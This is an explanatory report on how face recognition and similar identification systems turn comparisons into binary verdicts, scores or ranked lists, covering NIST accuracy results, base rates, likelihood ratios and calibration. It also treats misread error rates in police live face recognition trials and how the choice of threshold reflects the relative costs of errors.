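# Binary verdicts, match scores and ranked candidate lists: how the output of an automated identification system changes what its users do

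## How identification systems turn a comparison into an answer

An automated identification system compares a record from an unknown source, such as a photograph of a stranger or a fingerprint on a window frame, with records from known sources. Police use these systems to look for suspects, and border agencies use them to check travellers. About 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, mostly to open a phone or a banking app, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).

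All these systems compute how alike two records are. Whoever configures the software chooses whether it reports the result as a yes or no, a number, or a list of the closest records. A yes or no can trigger an action directly, such as opening a gate, while a number or a list needs a person to interpret it.

### One face search, step by step

Suppose a detective has a still from a shop's camera and wants to identify the man in it. The still is the *probe*, the image of an unknown person. The detective's force keeps photographs of people it has arrested, and this database of known people is the *gallery*.

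The software first finds the face in the still and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, a long list of numbers that engineers also call a template or an embedding. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting its parameters (tens of millions of numbers in most publicly available systems) to make the two vectors more alike if the photographs show the same person and less alike if they show different people. The network can then produce usable vectors for people who were not in the training photographs, so a police force can load its own gallery.

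The search itself is a long run of comparisons between the probe's vector and the vector of each gallery photograph. Each comparison yields a *similarity score*. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, as Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias*, explain. For vectors **a** and **b**:

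s = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it can fall below 0. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports the scores that a research system produced for 78 pairs of faces. Pairs of different people scored between −0.12 and 0.39, averaging 0.15. Pairs of the same person scored between 0.42 and 0.84, averaging 0.67. A cutoff of 0.4 therefore sorted every pair correctly. A cutoff like this is called the *threshold*, and the system reports a match only when the score reaches it.

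Scores and thresholds do not carry over from one product to another. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a lecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows several algorithms' results for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match on its scale, while a 2014 algorithm from NEC gave it 0.562, a failure to match on its scale. No algorithm's score is the probability that two photographs show the same person.

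The table below compares the detective's probe with an invented gallery of six people, using a scale like the one in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

| Gallery record | Similarity score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.40 | Place in a ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | No match | 5 |
| B | 0.38 | No match | 2 |
| C | 0.07 | No match | 6 |
| D | 0.46 | Match | 1 |
| E | 0.35 | No match | 3 |
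| F | 0.29 | No match | 4 |

A system that gives a *binary verdict* returns only "match" for record D. If the system reports scores, the detective also learns that D scored only 0.06 above the threshold and that B's score is not far below D's. If it returns a *candidate list* of three, the detective gets D, B and E in that order, and a person called the *reviewer* has to compare each of them with the still. Many lists print the scores beside the ranks. Without the scores, the detective can't tell how far apart the candidates are, because D, B and E would appear in the same order if D had scored 0.84.

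### One comparison or millions

A passport gate has the simpler task of checking whether a traveller is the person in the passport photograph. The traveller lays the passport on a scanner, a camera photographs the traveller's face, and the software compares the two pictures. Engineers call this one-to-one comparison, or verification. The detective's search is one-to-many, because the software compares one probe with every record in the gallery to find out who the man is, if he is in the gallery.

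Searching is harder because every added record is another chance for a stranger to resemble the probe. Take a system that wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. At a passport gate that is a strict setting. With the same threshold and a gallery of 1.6 million strangers, the system would return 1.6 wrong people per search on average. To keep wrong answers down to 3 searches in 1,000, the agency would have to raise the threshold until strangers matched only about twice in a billion comparisons. (The second calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which they are not quite: a gallery may hold the probe's twin or several photographs of one look-alike.)

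### When the right person is not in the gallery

At a border gate there is always a photograph to compare with the traveller, but a police database may not include the person being searched for. That person may never have been arrested, or another force may hold the photograph. Grother lists the conditions under which a face search will succeed: a recent leading algorithm, a photograph of the person in the database, not too many years between the photographs, no manipulation of the image, and reasonable image quality. An agency can choose its algorithm and check the quality of the image it is searching with. It usually cannot know beforehand whether the person is in the database, because that is part of what it wants to find out.

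If D is the right man and we remove him from the table, a search with a threshold of 0.40 now returns nobody, which is correct. A search that lists the top three with no threshold returns B, E and F, with B first at 0.38, because some record always has the highest score. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate at 100% when the right person is absent and there is no threshold, because every search produces candidates and all of them are wrong. The reviewer can then reach the correct answer only by rejecting the whole list.

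How often reviewers face lists that contain only wrong people depends on the *base rate*, which is how often the true source is present. If the gallery holds the right person for 60 of every 100 probes, the other 40 lists contain only wrong people, however good the algorithm is. At a passport gate, the base rate is the share of travellers who carry their own passport, which is very high. Mueller and colleagues point out that impostors usually make up half of all pairs in laboratory tests of face matching, a far higher share than any border officer meets. In their own test, 10% of pairs were impostors.

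### Two errors and two modes

A system or a reviewer can make a *false match*, which joins two records from different people, or a *miss*, which fails to join two records of the same person. If D is back in the table and the man in the still is really E, the verdict at 0.40 contains both errors, because it reports D and leaves out E. If the agency lowers the threshold to 0.35, the search returns E, but also B and D. If it raises the threshold to 0.50, the search returns nobody. Raising a threshold reduces false matches but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so whoever sets it decides which error will be more common. The list of three includes E in third place, but to identify him the reviewer would have to choose him over two people the algorithm ranked higher.

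NIST, which runs the best-known public tests of face search, measures each algorithm in two modes. In *identification* mode, the threshold is above zero and the system returns only candidates who reach it. (The word is also a general name for one-to-many search.) NIST's Patrick Grother also calls this mode "lights out", because the system can reach its conclusion without a reviewer. In *investigation* mode, the threshold is zero, the system returns a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores, and a person reviews them. Grother gives the example of a list of eight candidates whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the same search would return only the first. He compares investigation mode to a page of web search results and identification mode to the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button.

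An agency can also combine a threshold with human review. In Grother's sketch of the product sold by Clearview AI, whose gallery consists of photographs from the internet, a threshold limits the candidates and a person compares each one with the probe. If the search returns no candidates, the user can lower the threshold.

*FRVT 1:N Identification*, the vendor Neurotechnology's account of NIST's results from March 2023, describes a different measure of error for each mode. In identification mode, a false positive is a search for someone who is not in the gallery that returns at least one candidate above the threshold. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that this happens in 0.3% of such searches, then counts how often the algorithm fails to return a person who is in the gallery. In investigation mode, every search returns somebody, so a false positive rate would be pointless. NIST counts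 only how often the right person, when present, is not ranked first. An investigation error rate of 0.1% therefore does not cover searches for people who are not in the gallery.

Fingerprint search works the same way. NIST's *IARPA N2N (Sequestered)*, a set of fingerprint results, also reports misses both by rank and by threshold. Apps that identify species from photographs and detectors of AI-written text also score each possible answer, then show a ranked list, a number or a verdict.

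### How accurate the leading algorithms are

The best algorithms make few errors with good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists cites NIST figures from early 2025 for the leading algorithm, which searched a gallery of 1.6 million police mugshots using mugshots as probes. When false positives were limited to 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery, the algorithm missed 0.05% of the people who were in it, or one in 2,000. For one-to-one comparison of mugshots, the best algorithm on 30 March 2026 missed one matching pair in 500 at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. Because the tests and thresholds differ, the two miss rates do not show that one task is easier than the other.

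IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that its newest algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's one-to-many mugshot tests, including one with 12 million people in the gallery. The company also reported that the algorithm made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. The announcement gives rankings and percentage improvements but no error rates.

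The type of photograph affects miss rates more than a year or two of progress does. NIST's March 2023 results, as Neurotechnology reports them, show both modes side by side, though miss rates have since fallen. Each cell gives the lowest miss rate that any algorithm reached, so different cells may come from different algorithms.

| Photographs compared | People or images in gallery | Misses, identification mode (0.3% false positives) | Misses, investigation mode (not in first place) |
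|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot and mugshot | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Mugshot and cheap webcam | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Visa portrait and border-crossing photo | 1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| Border photos ten or more years apart | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 0.45% |
| Visa portrait and immigration kiosk | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 3.87% |
| Frontal mugshot and profile | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 5.17% |

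The kiosk photographs are poor because the camera sits above a touchscreen, people look down at the screen, and the frame cuts off part of the face when someone is very tall or very short. The Federation's more recent figure for the same kind of comparison is about one miss in 30, from the system that did best on mugshots.

The best algorithms often miss about as many people with a threshold as without one, but for others the difference is large. In the kiosk test, Neurotechnology's entry missed 24.12% of people with a threshold and 5.10% without one. In most of the extra misses, the right person had the highest score in the gallery, but that score was below the threshold. A candidate list is useful because it recovers people whom a threshold would miss, although it also returns somebody for every search.

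An agency's algorithm may also not be among the most accurate. More than 350 algorithms have gone through NIST's one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026), and one ranked just above the middle failed to match about 1% of same-person pairs of border photographs when set to allow one false match in a million comparisons. False match rates also vary between groups of people. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top algorithm of March 2025 falsely matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. The rate for the second group is uncertain because the data include few of these women, and some apparent false matches in such tests come from photographs filed under the wrong name.

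Grother illustrates what the best algorithms can and cannot find with a 2004 portrait of himself, placed in a gallery with 12 million other people. When the probe was a 2014 photograph in full profile, ten algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score. With one harder photograph, only one algorithm found the portrait, at rank 15, so a reviewer given a list of eight candidates would not have seen it. With another, no algorithm ranked the portrait in the first 50.

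The still from the shop camera is one of the hard photographs, and nobody has tables like NIST's for those. The Federation notes that large collections of passport photographs and mugshots come with known identities, but that no large collection of surveillance images does. It expects that searches with poor images may produce errors many orders of magnitude more often than tightly controlled one-to-one comparisons.

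## What a match score says and how people misread it

The Federation of American Scientists notes that some systems attach a confidence level to each match, and that this level may differ from the true probability that the match is right. A detective who sees 0.46 beside a photograph may read it as a 46% chance that this is the right man. If a colleague then writes "46 percent match" in the case file, the next reader will probably read it the same way. An arrest described later in this report involved an "85 percent match".

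"Percent match" can refer to four different quantities. The software computes a *similarity score*, which measures how alike two records are on one algorithm's own scale. A *percentile* is the share of different-person pairs that score lower. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is if the two photographs show the same person than if they show different people. The detective wants the *probability of a shared source*, which is the chance that the photographs show the same person, given everything the detective knows.

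### Four numbers for one photograph

Record D in the invented gallery scored 0.46. D's other three numbers depend on how scores are usually distributed. Suppose that scores from comparing different people follow a bell curve around 0.15 and scores from comparing the same person follow another around 0.67, the averages in Hua and colleagues' experiment, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 0.12, an invented figure that roughly fits the experiment's ranges. The table treats D as the only person the detective compares with the still.

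| Quantity | Value for D | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 0.46 | Closeness of the two vectors on this algorithm's scale |
| Percentile | 99.5 | 99.5% of different-person pairs score lower |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | The score is six times as probable if D is the man in the still as it is if he is not |
| Probability of a shared source | 40% or 0.6% | 40% if the detective already gave D a 1 in 10 chance, 0.6% if 1 in 1,000 |

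The percentile is weaker evidence than it sounds. One stranger in 200 scores at least as high as D, so a gallery of a million strangers would contain about 5,000 such people.

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1 in 10 chance means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

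odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

Multiplying 1/9 by 6 gives odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. If the detective had no reason to suspect D and gave him a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same photograph and score would raise the probability to only 0.6%.

The rule also separates an expert's job from a court's. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces this division to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who wrote about it in 1977. The expert supplies the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury combines it with their own prior odds. Someone who has only compared two faces knows nothing about alibis, so they can't give the probability that the defendant is the man in the still.

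### From scores to likelihood ratios

To turn scores into likelihood ratios, an analyst needs pairs of records already known to match or not match. *An algorithm for forensic toolmark comparisons* (2023) shows the basic method using the scratches tools leave on surfaces. The analyst plots one curve of scores for marks from the same tool and another for marks from different tools. The likelihood ratio at any score is the height of the first curve divided by the height of the second. A ratio of 20 means that the score is 20 times more likely if the same tool made both marks than if different tools did.

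With the two bell curves assumed for D, the relation between score *s* and likelihood ratio (LR) is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln LR = 36.1*s* − 14.8

A score of 0.41 gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither answer. A score of 0.38 gives a ratio of about one third, so it counts against a shared source even though it is far above the average for strangers. A score of 0.50 gives a ratio of 26, more than four times the ratio at 0.46.

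Analysts often skip the curves and fit the line by logistic regression. This method finds the slope and intercept that best separate same-source from different-source pairs in the analyst's collection, then uses them to compute the odds that a pair with a given score shares a source. Dividing those odds by the collection's ratio of same-source to different-source pairs gives the likelihood ratio. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) explains that the conversion shifts and stretches the scores but keeps their order. Logistic regression can also merge several systems' scores into one ratio, with a separate weight for each system. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) mentions an alternative, Pool Adjacent Violators, which fits a rising series of steps instead of a line.

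Statisticians call this step *calibration*. Stated probabilities are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the pairs given an 80% probability share a source. Likelihood ratios are well calibrated if, for example, a ratio of 100 occurs 100 times as often among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. A ratio that fails this test does not measure the weight of the evidence.

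Finding suitable pairs is the hard part. For disputed texts, *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) requires calibration texts that reflect the conditions of the case. Matching the texts on a further variable such as dialect may leave too few, so the analyst has to decide which differences to tolerate. For faces, according to *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), calibration requires a large amount of data that represents the case in image quality and demographic group.

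In the shop-camera example, suppose that poor images pull same-person scores down, so that their curve centres on 0.45 instead of 0.67, while strangers' scores stay the same. D's score of 0.46 then has a likelihood ratio of about 28. Suppose instead that the same-person curve is unchanged, but the man belongs to a group whose members the algorithm tends to confuse, so that strangers' scores centre on 0.25. D's ratio is then 1, which makes the score worthless as evidence. An analyst who calibrated on ordinary photographs would report a ratio of 6 in both cases. Analysts often can't tell which curves to use, because no large collection of surveillance images comes with known identities.

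Very large likelihood ratios need especially good data. The formula above converts a score of 0.84 into a ratio of over 5 million, but Hua and colleagues tested only 78 pairs of faces, too few to show that strangers produce such a score millions of times less often than matching pairs do. That ratio comes almost entirely from the assumption that the curves are bell-shaped far out in their tails.

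A score also discards information. In principle, a likelihood ratio weighs how similar two records are against how typical their features are in the population. Two faces that share an unusual scar might get the same score as two that share an ordinary nose, though the scar is much stronger evidence. A ratio computed from the score alone can't distinguish these cases, whereas a "feature-based" ratio models the measurements themselves.

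A binary verdict discards even more information. With the original curves and a threshold of 0.40, pairs of the same person pass about 53 times as often as pairs of strangers, so the word "match" has a likelihood ratio of about 53. That ratio is the same whether the pair scored 0.41, a score whose own ratio is 1, or 0.84. A pair that scored 0.39 is not reported as a match. Forensic statisticians call this problem the "cliff-edge effect". Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) use the term in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* and recommend computing a ratio from the full measurements wherever the data allow it.

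### A candidate from a gallery of a million

A police search usually starts with no suspect, so the odds that any given person is the source are very low before the comparison. Suppose that a gallery contains 1,000,000 people and that an unrelated person passes the threshold once in 100,000 comparisons. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the true source is in the gallery, and that the search finds him 95% of the time when he is.

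The expected number of false candidates per search is 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000, or 10. (If the true source is in the gallery there are only 999,999 strangers, which makes no practical difference.) The expected number of true candidates is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. Over many searches, the share of listed candidates who are the true source is therefore:

0.475 / (10 + 0.475) = 4.5%

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a single candidate. The true source passes the threshold with probability 0.95 and a stranger with probability 0.00001, so the likelihood ratio for passing is 95,000. Before the search, each person in the gallery has half of a one-in-a-million chance of being the source, or odds of about 1 to 2,000,000. Multiplying these odds by 95,000 gives 0.0475, which is a probability of 4.5%.

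The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Search | False candidates expected | True candidates expected | Chance that a listed candidate is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 0.475 | 4.5% |
| Gallery of 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 83% |
| Gallery of 10 million | 100 | 0.475 | 0.5% |
| Source present in 1 search out of 10 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.9% |
| Strangers pass once in 100 million comparisons | 0.01 | 0.475 | 98% |

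The table doesn't account for the fact that a larger gallery is more likely to include the right person. But even if the gallery of a million always held the true source, a listed candidate would be the source only 8.7% of the time. The stricter threshold in the last row helps far more, but that row's result depends on the search still finding 95% of the people who are in the gallery. The best algorithms can do that with good mugshots. With a blurred still, a threshold that strict might exclude the right person as well as strangers.

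The 4.5% is an average over everyone listed. A candidate who scored far above the threshold is more likely to be the thief than one who barely passed. Other evidence also changes the starting odds, which drop to zero for a candidate who was in prison on the day of the theft.

An investigator may conclude that, because only one stranger in 100,000 would pass, this candidate has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a stranger. The real chance is over 95%. This mistake, the *prosecutor's fallacy*, treats the probability of the evidence if the person is innocent as the probability that the person is innocent given the evidence. In terms of likelihood ratios, it treats the ratio as the final odds and ignores the odds before the comparison. The opposite mistake, the *defence attorney's fallacy*, is to dismiss the match because about ten other people would pass as well. The search has still raised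 each candidate's chance of being the person sought from 1 in 2,000,000 to about 1 in 22, which is useful to a detective with no other lead.

In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) tested both mistakes by asking undergraduates to judge a suspect's probable guilt from written descriptions of a case. Some descriptions gave the rarity of a matching characteristic as a conditional probability, roughly the chance that an innocent person would match. Others gave the percentage of people who have the characteristic. The students made more errors in the prosecution's favour when given the conditional probability and more in the defence's favour when given the percentage, although both carried the same information.

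### What an error rate is divided by

Published error rates can mislead in a similar way, because they depend on what the errors are divided by. From 22 June to 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia parked marked vans with cameras in public places. Software compared each passing face with a list of people the police were looking for, and alerted officers when a score passed the threshold. According to Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, of which 9 were incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Its figures for the first three months, reported in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, led to a similar percentage. For the full period, dividing by the number of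 alerts instead gives an error rate of about 3%.

| Incorrect alerts as a share of | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 8 of 905,117 (0.0009%) | 9 of 1,380,882 (0.00065%) |
| Alerts | 8 of 209 (3.8%) | 9 of 292 (3.1%) |

The first row is relevant to a passer-by, and shows that about one scan in 153,000 led to a wrong alert. An officer looking at an alert needs the second row, which shows that about one alert in 32 was wrong. Dividing by the number of faces scanned makes almost any number of mistakes look small. If all 292 alerts had been wrong, the rate would still have been only 0.02%.

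A third total is the number of comparisons. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts the list at around 4,000 people, so the software made roughly 5.5 billion comparisons, and about one in every 600 million was wrong. Engineers call this error rate per comparison the "false match rate". Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* uses the term for the 0.00065%, which is a rate per face. Anyone who compared that figure with a laboratory's rate per comparison would think the van's system was thousands of times worse than it was.

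Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia would calculate the error rate from a fourth total, the 122 people arrested. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports his argument that the true rate will be known only after those people have been to court, and would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. But a court may acquit someone whom the software identified correctly, so this figure would measure the strength of the criminal cases more than the accuracy of the matches. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers spoke to all nine people wrongly flagged and arrested none of them.

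The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many people on the list walk past. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, far fewer per face than in the trial as a whole. If wrong alerts came at the trial's average rate per face, one or two of those 15, about 10%, would have been wrong. Even with the same software and threshold, an officer at the show would have had more reason to doubt an alert than in the trial overall.

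Essex Police in England had one false alert in 383,356 scans, which Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports as 99.9997% accuracy. The system raised only 61 alerts, so 1.6% of its alerts were wrong. A system that never raised an alert would have scored 100% on the same measure of accuracy. None of these rates includes misses, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlists walked past without an alert.

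Earlier police systems produced a much higher share of false alerts. In one British trial in 2018 and 2019, the share of matches that proved correct after an identity check peaked at 44% and was zero on two dates, according to Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials*. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, calls on police to publish false alerts per scan and per alert, along with the interventions that followed and any serious errors discovered later. Western Australia's police already publish the counts needed to calculate both rates, though their headline percentage is per scan.

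People can also misread the percentages from detectors of AI-written text. If a detector prints "40%" above a student's essay, the figure may be the share of the text that the software flagged, but the teacher may read it as a 40% chance that the student cheated. The detector could print the same figure for a student who copied 40% of the essay from a chatbot and for one who wrote all of it but had 40% wrongly flagged. The teacher can't tell from the percentage which of these happened, or whether the course allowed chatbots.

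### How people read likelihood ratios

Forensic and statistical organisations in Europe, Australia and the United States recommend that experts report likelihood ratios, but these can also be misread. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) warns that someone who hears a likelihood ratio of 100 may commit the prosecutor's fallacy and conclude that the suspect is 100 times more likely to be guilty than innocent.

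Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how people understand these ratios. Most of the experiments gave participants a written case, and many asked them, before and after an expert's report, how likely the suspect was to be guilty or to be the source of the evidence. Dividing the odds after the report by the odds before it gives the *effective likelihood ratio*, which is the weight the person actually gave the evidence. A juror who moves from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1 has used an effective ratio of 8, whatever number the expert gave.

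People usually gave the evidence much less weight than the expert's ratio justified. When the expert reported a ratio of 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. If a juror initially sees a 1 in 10 chance that the defendant is the source, a ratio of 1 million should raise that probability to 99.999%, but an effective ratio of 10 raises it only to 53%.

Some of this shortfall comes from how the experiments were designed. A participant who has to answer with a whole percentage between 1 and 99 can't show an effective ratio above 9,801. In seven of the papers, participants judged guilt, although the expert's ratio concerned only the source of a trace, and a defendant may have left a fingerprint for an innocent reason. Participants may also have doubted the expert. In an experiment by Thompson and Newman, people responded less to the same ratios when they came from shoe prints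 than from DNA, and one can reasonably doubt that a shoe print could justify a ratio of a million.

People also had trouble telling large ratios apart. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested five values, participants gave similar weight to 5 and 55, and greater but again similar weight to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Looking across the studies, Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into low and high, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. They offer this as a hypothesis, since most experiments tested only two values.

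Estimates of how many people commit the prosecutor's fallacy vary greatly with the task. Some studies showed participants a fallacious statement and asked whether it was correct. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, 86% of those who saw a likelihood ratio accepted at least one of two such statements, compared with 78% of those who saw the probability that a random person would match and 26% of those who saw a verbal description. Bali and colleagues found high rates with all three formats, at 93%, 74% and 84% respectively.

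Professionals did better on this kind of task, though some still failed it. Taroni and Aitken tested students and professionals on excerpts from real case transcripts. Forensic-medicine students accepted the fallacious excerpts 69% of the time, forensic-science students 32% and criminal-justice professionals 15%.

Fewer participants made the mistake when they reasoned for themselves than when they were given a fallacious statement to endorse. Nance and Morris told former jurors and members of a jury pool about a match that 4% of the population would share. An answer of 96% for the chance that the defendant was the source indicated the mistake. That answer came from 2% of participants who heard the evidence as a random-match probability and 8% of those who heard it as a likelihood ratio. The higher rates among participants shown a fallacious statement may come partly from their agreeing with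 any sentence that resembles the testimony. Those rates are still relevant to a trial, where a lawyer can state the fallacy and ask the jury to accept it.

Explaining likelihood ratios has helped little so far. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of an expert who reported a ratio of 30 or 3,000 for a voice comparison, with or without an explanation of what a likelihood ratio is. The figures here exclude people who started at even odds, because for them correct reasoning and the prosecutor's fallacy give the same answer. Of the 232 remaining people who heard the explanation, 7 (3%) updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not (0.7%). The answers of 13% of people who heard the explanation and 17% of those who did not fitted the fallacy, a difference the researchers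 did not consider evidence of improvement.

*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests giving readers a small table that shows how a ratio changes several starting odds. Nance and Morris tested such a chart, and 9% of the people who saw it gave the fallacious answer, about the same share as among those who didn't. The format may matter less when people read a full report. Bali and Martire gave participants an entire expert report, and their assessments did not differ significantly whether the result was expressed as a likelihood ratio, a random-match probability, a verbal term or a categorical conclusion. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, points out that this conflicts with earlier studies, which used short extracts.

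### When words replace the number

Many experts translate the ratio into words. On one widely used European scale, a ratio from 2 to 10 is "weak support", 10 to 100 is "moderate", 100 to 1,000 is "moderately strong", 1,000 to 10,000 is "strong", 10,000 to a million is "very strong", and anything higher is "extremely strong". The boundaries are conventions and vary between organisations. "Much more probable" means 1,000 to 10,000 on one version of this scale, but 100 to 1,000 in guidance from the UK's Forensic Science Regulator. Scales also shifted upwards after DNA typing began to produce much larger ratios than older methods.

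Describing weak evidence in words can lead people to draw the opposite conclusion from the one it supports. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and people recruited online. The first used likelihood ratios of 4.5, 450 and 495,000, given either as numbers or as words. A ratio of 4.5 should make guilt somewhat more likely, but when the expert called it "weak or limited" support for the prosecution, participants typically became less convinced of guilt than they had been before. Over half of them made this mistake, according to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers. Psychologists call it the *weak evidence effect*. A likely explanation is that people assume the prosecution has nothing better and conclude that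 its case is poor.

In a 2014 follow-up, Martire and colleagues compared ways of presenting a ratio of 5.5. The weak evidence effect appeared in 64% of participants who read only the words, 32% of those who also saw the whole verbal scale, 38% of those who saw a mark on a line, and 13% of those who read the number. Numbers therefore protect against this error. Words may protect against the prosecutor's fallacy, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the fallacious statements in Thompson and Newman's study resembled the numerical testimony more than the verbal testimony.

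The words of a conclusion can also be wrong, even when people read them correctly. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) reanalysed tests in which forensic face examiners judged pairs of photographs whose true answer was known. It compared how often examiners gave each answer for the same person and for different people, in effect treating the answers as a score and calibrating it.

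In one of these tests, run by NIST, 57 examiners each judged 20 pairs. They chose the top answer, "strong support" for the same person, in 158 of 684 judgments of matching pairs (23%) and in 4 of 456 judgments of non-matching pairs (0.9%). Dividing 23% by 0.9% gives a likelihood ratio of about 26. Aggadi and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for the whole spread of answers to each pair, and the highest ratio they found in this test was about 27. On the usual scale, "strong support" means a likelihood ratio of at least 1,000, but the highest in any of the tests they analysed was 506.

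Some of the tests deliberately used difficult pairs, such as masked faces or photographs taken many years apart, so easier casework might justify higher ratios. The model also pools many examiners, and the judgments of the best may justify stronger wording than those of the group. But the NIST test contained only eight non-matching pairs, far too few to support a face examiner's claim of a ratio in the thousands. Based on this test, a juror who treats a face examiner's "strong support" as a ratio of 10 or 20 is closer to the truth than one who takes the published scale literally.

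## Who chooses the threshold

Suppose the detective knows there is a 40% chance that D is the man in the still. That is enough to justify looking D up in the force's records, but far too little to justify arresting him. The evidence is the same in both cases, but a mistaken arrest would do much more harm. It would put an innocent man in a cell, while a mistaken records search would waste a few minutes.

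### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is the right person, C_fp the cost of acting against the wrong person (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of failing to act against the right one (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fp, because it is a mistake only if the candidate is someone else. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_fn. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

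*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a wrongful arrest is nine times as bad as failing to arrest the right man, the cut-off for an arrest is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If failing to check the right man's record is 19 times as bad as a needless check, the cut-off for a check is 1 / (1 + 19), or 0.05. At 40%, the detective should check D's record but not arrest him. These ratios are invented, and people disagree about the real ones. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a ratio of 10 to 1 for convictions, or a cut-off of 0.91.

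Software applies its threshold to scores, so the cut-off has to go through Bayes' rule first. With the two bell curves assumed earlier for D, the scores needed are:

| Chance given to D before the comparison | Score needed for a records check | Score needed for an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

No single threshold suits both actions, or even the same action in two different inquiries. Whoever sets a system to report a match at 0.40 therefore decides, knowingly or not, how bad a miss is relative to a needless action. For a user who starts from a 1 in 10 chance, 0.40 is the best threshold if a miss is about 13 times as bad as a needless action, but for a user who starts from 1 in 1,000, a miss would have to be about 1,400 times as bad.

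With a binary verdict, a vendor or an administrator chooses the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* describes how British police forces that scan passers-by with live face recognition have made this choice differently. London's Metropolitan Police has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, the level that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, recommends. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and its policy allows a lower setting only with a full written rationale. Essex Police chose 55, on a different supplier's scale.

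An officer cannot tell from a threshold of 0.64 how whoever set it weighed false alerts against misses. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, is slightly more informative. The College advises that in most scenarios no more than 1 in 1,000 people who pass a live camera should set off a false alert. This limits false alerts without weighing them against misses.

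When a system outputs a score or a candidate list, the user has to choose the threshold, often without being told that there is a choice to make. A detective who sees a score of 0.46 and no verdict has to decide whether it is high enough, and another detective may decide differently. A reviewer given a list with no threshold in effect sets one by picking a candidate or rejecting them all.

### Why an ideal user prefers the score

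Anyone who has the score and the threshold can work out the verdict, but nobody can recover the score from the verdict. A user with scores can therefore follow any plan open to a user with verdicts, and can never do worse than that user if they choose the best plan available.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. One report is a blurred copy of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the true answer. Blackwell showed that every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the original as with the blurred copy, however they weigh the possible errors and whatever odds they start with. He also proved the converse, that if one report is at least as good as a second for every such decision-maker, the second is a blurred copy of the first.

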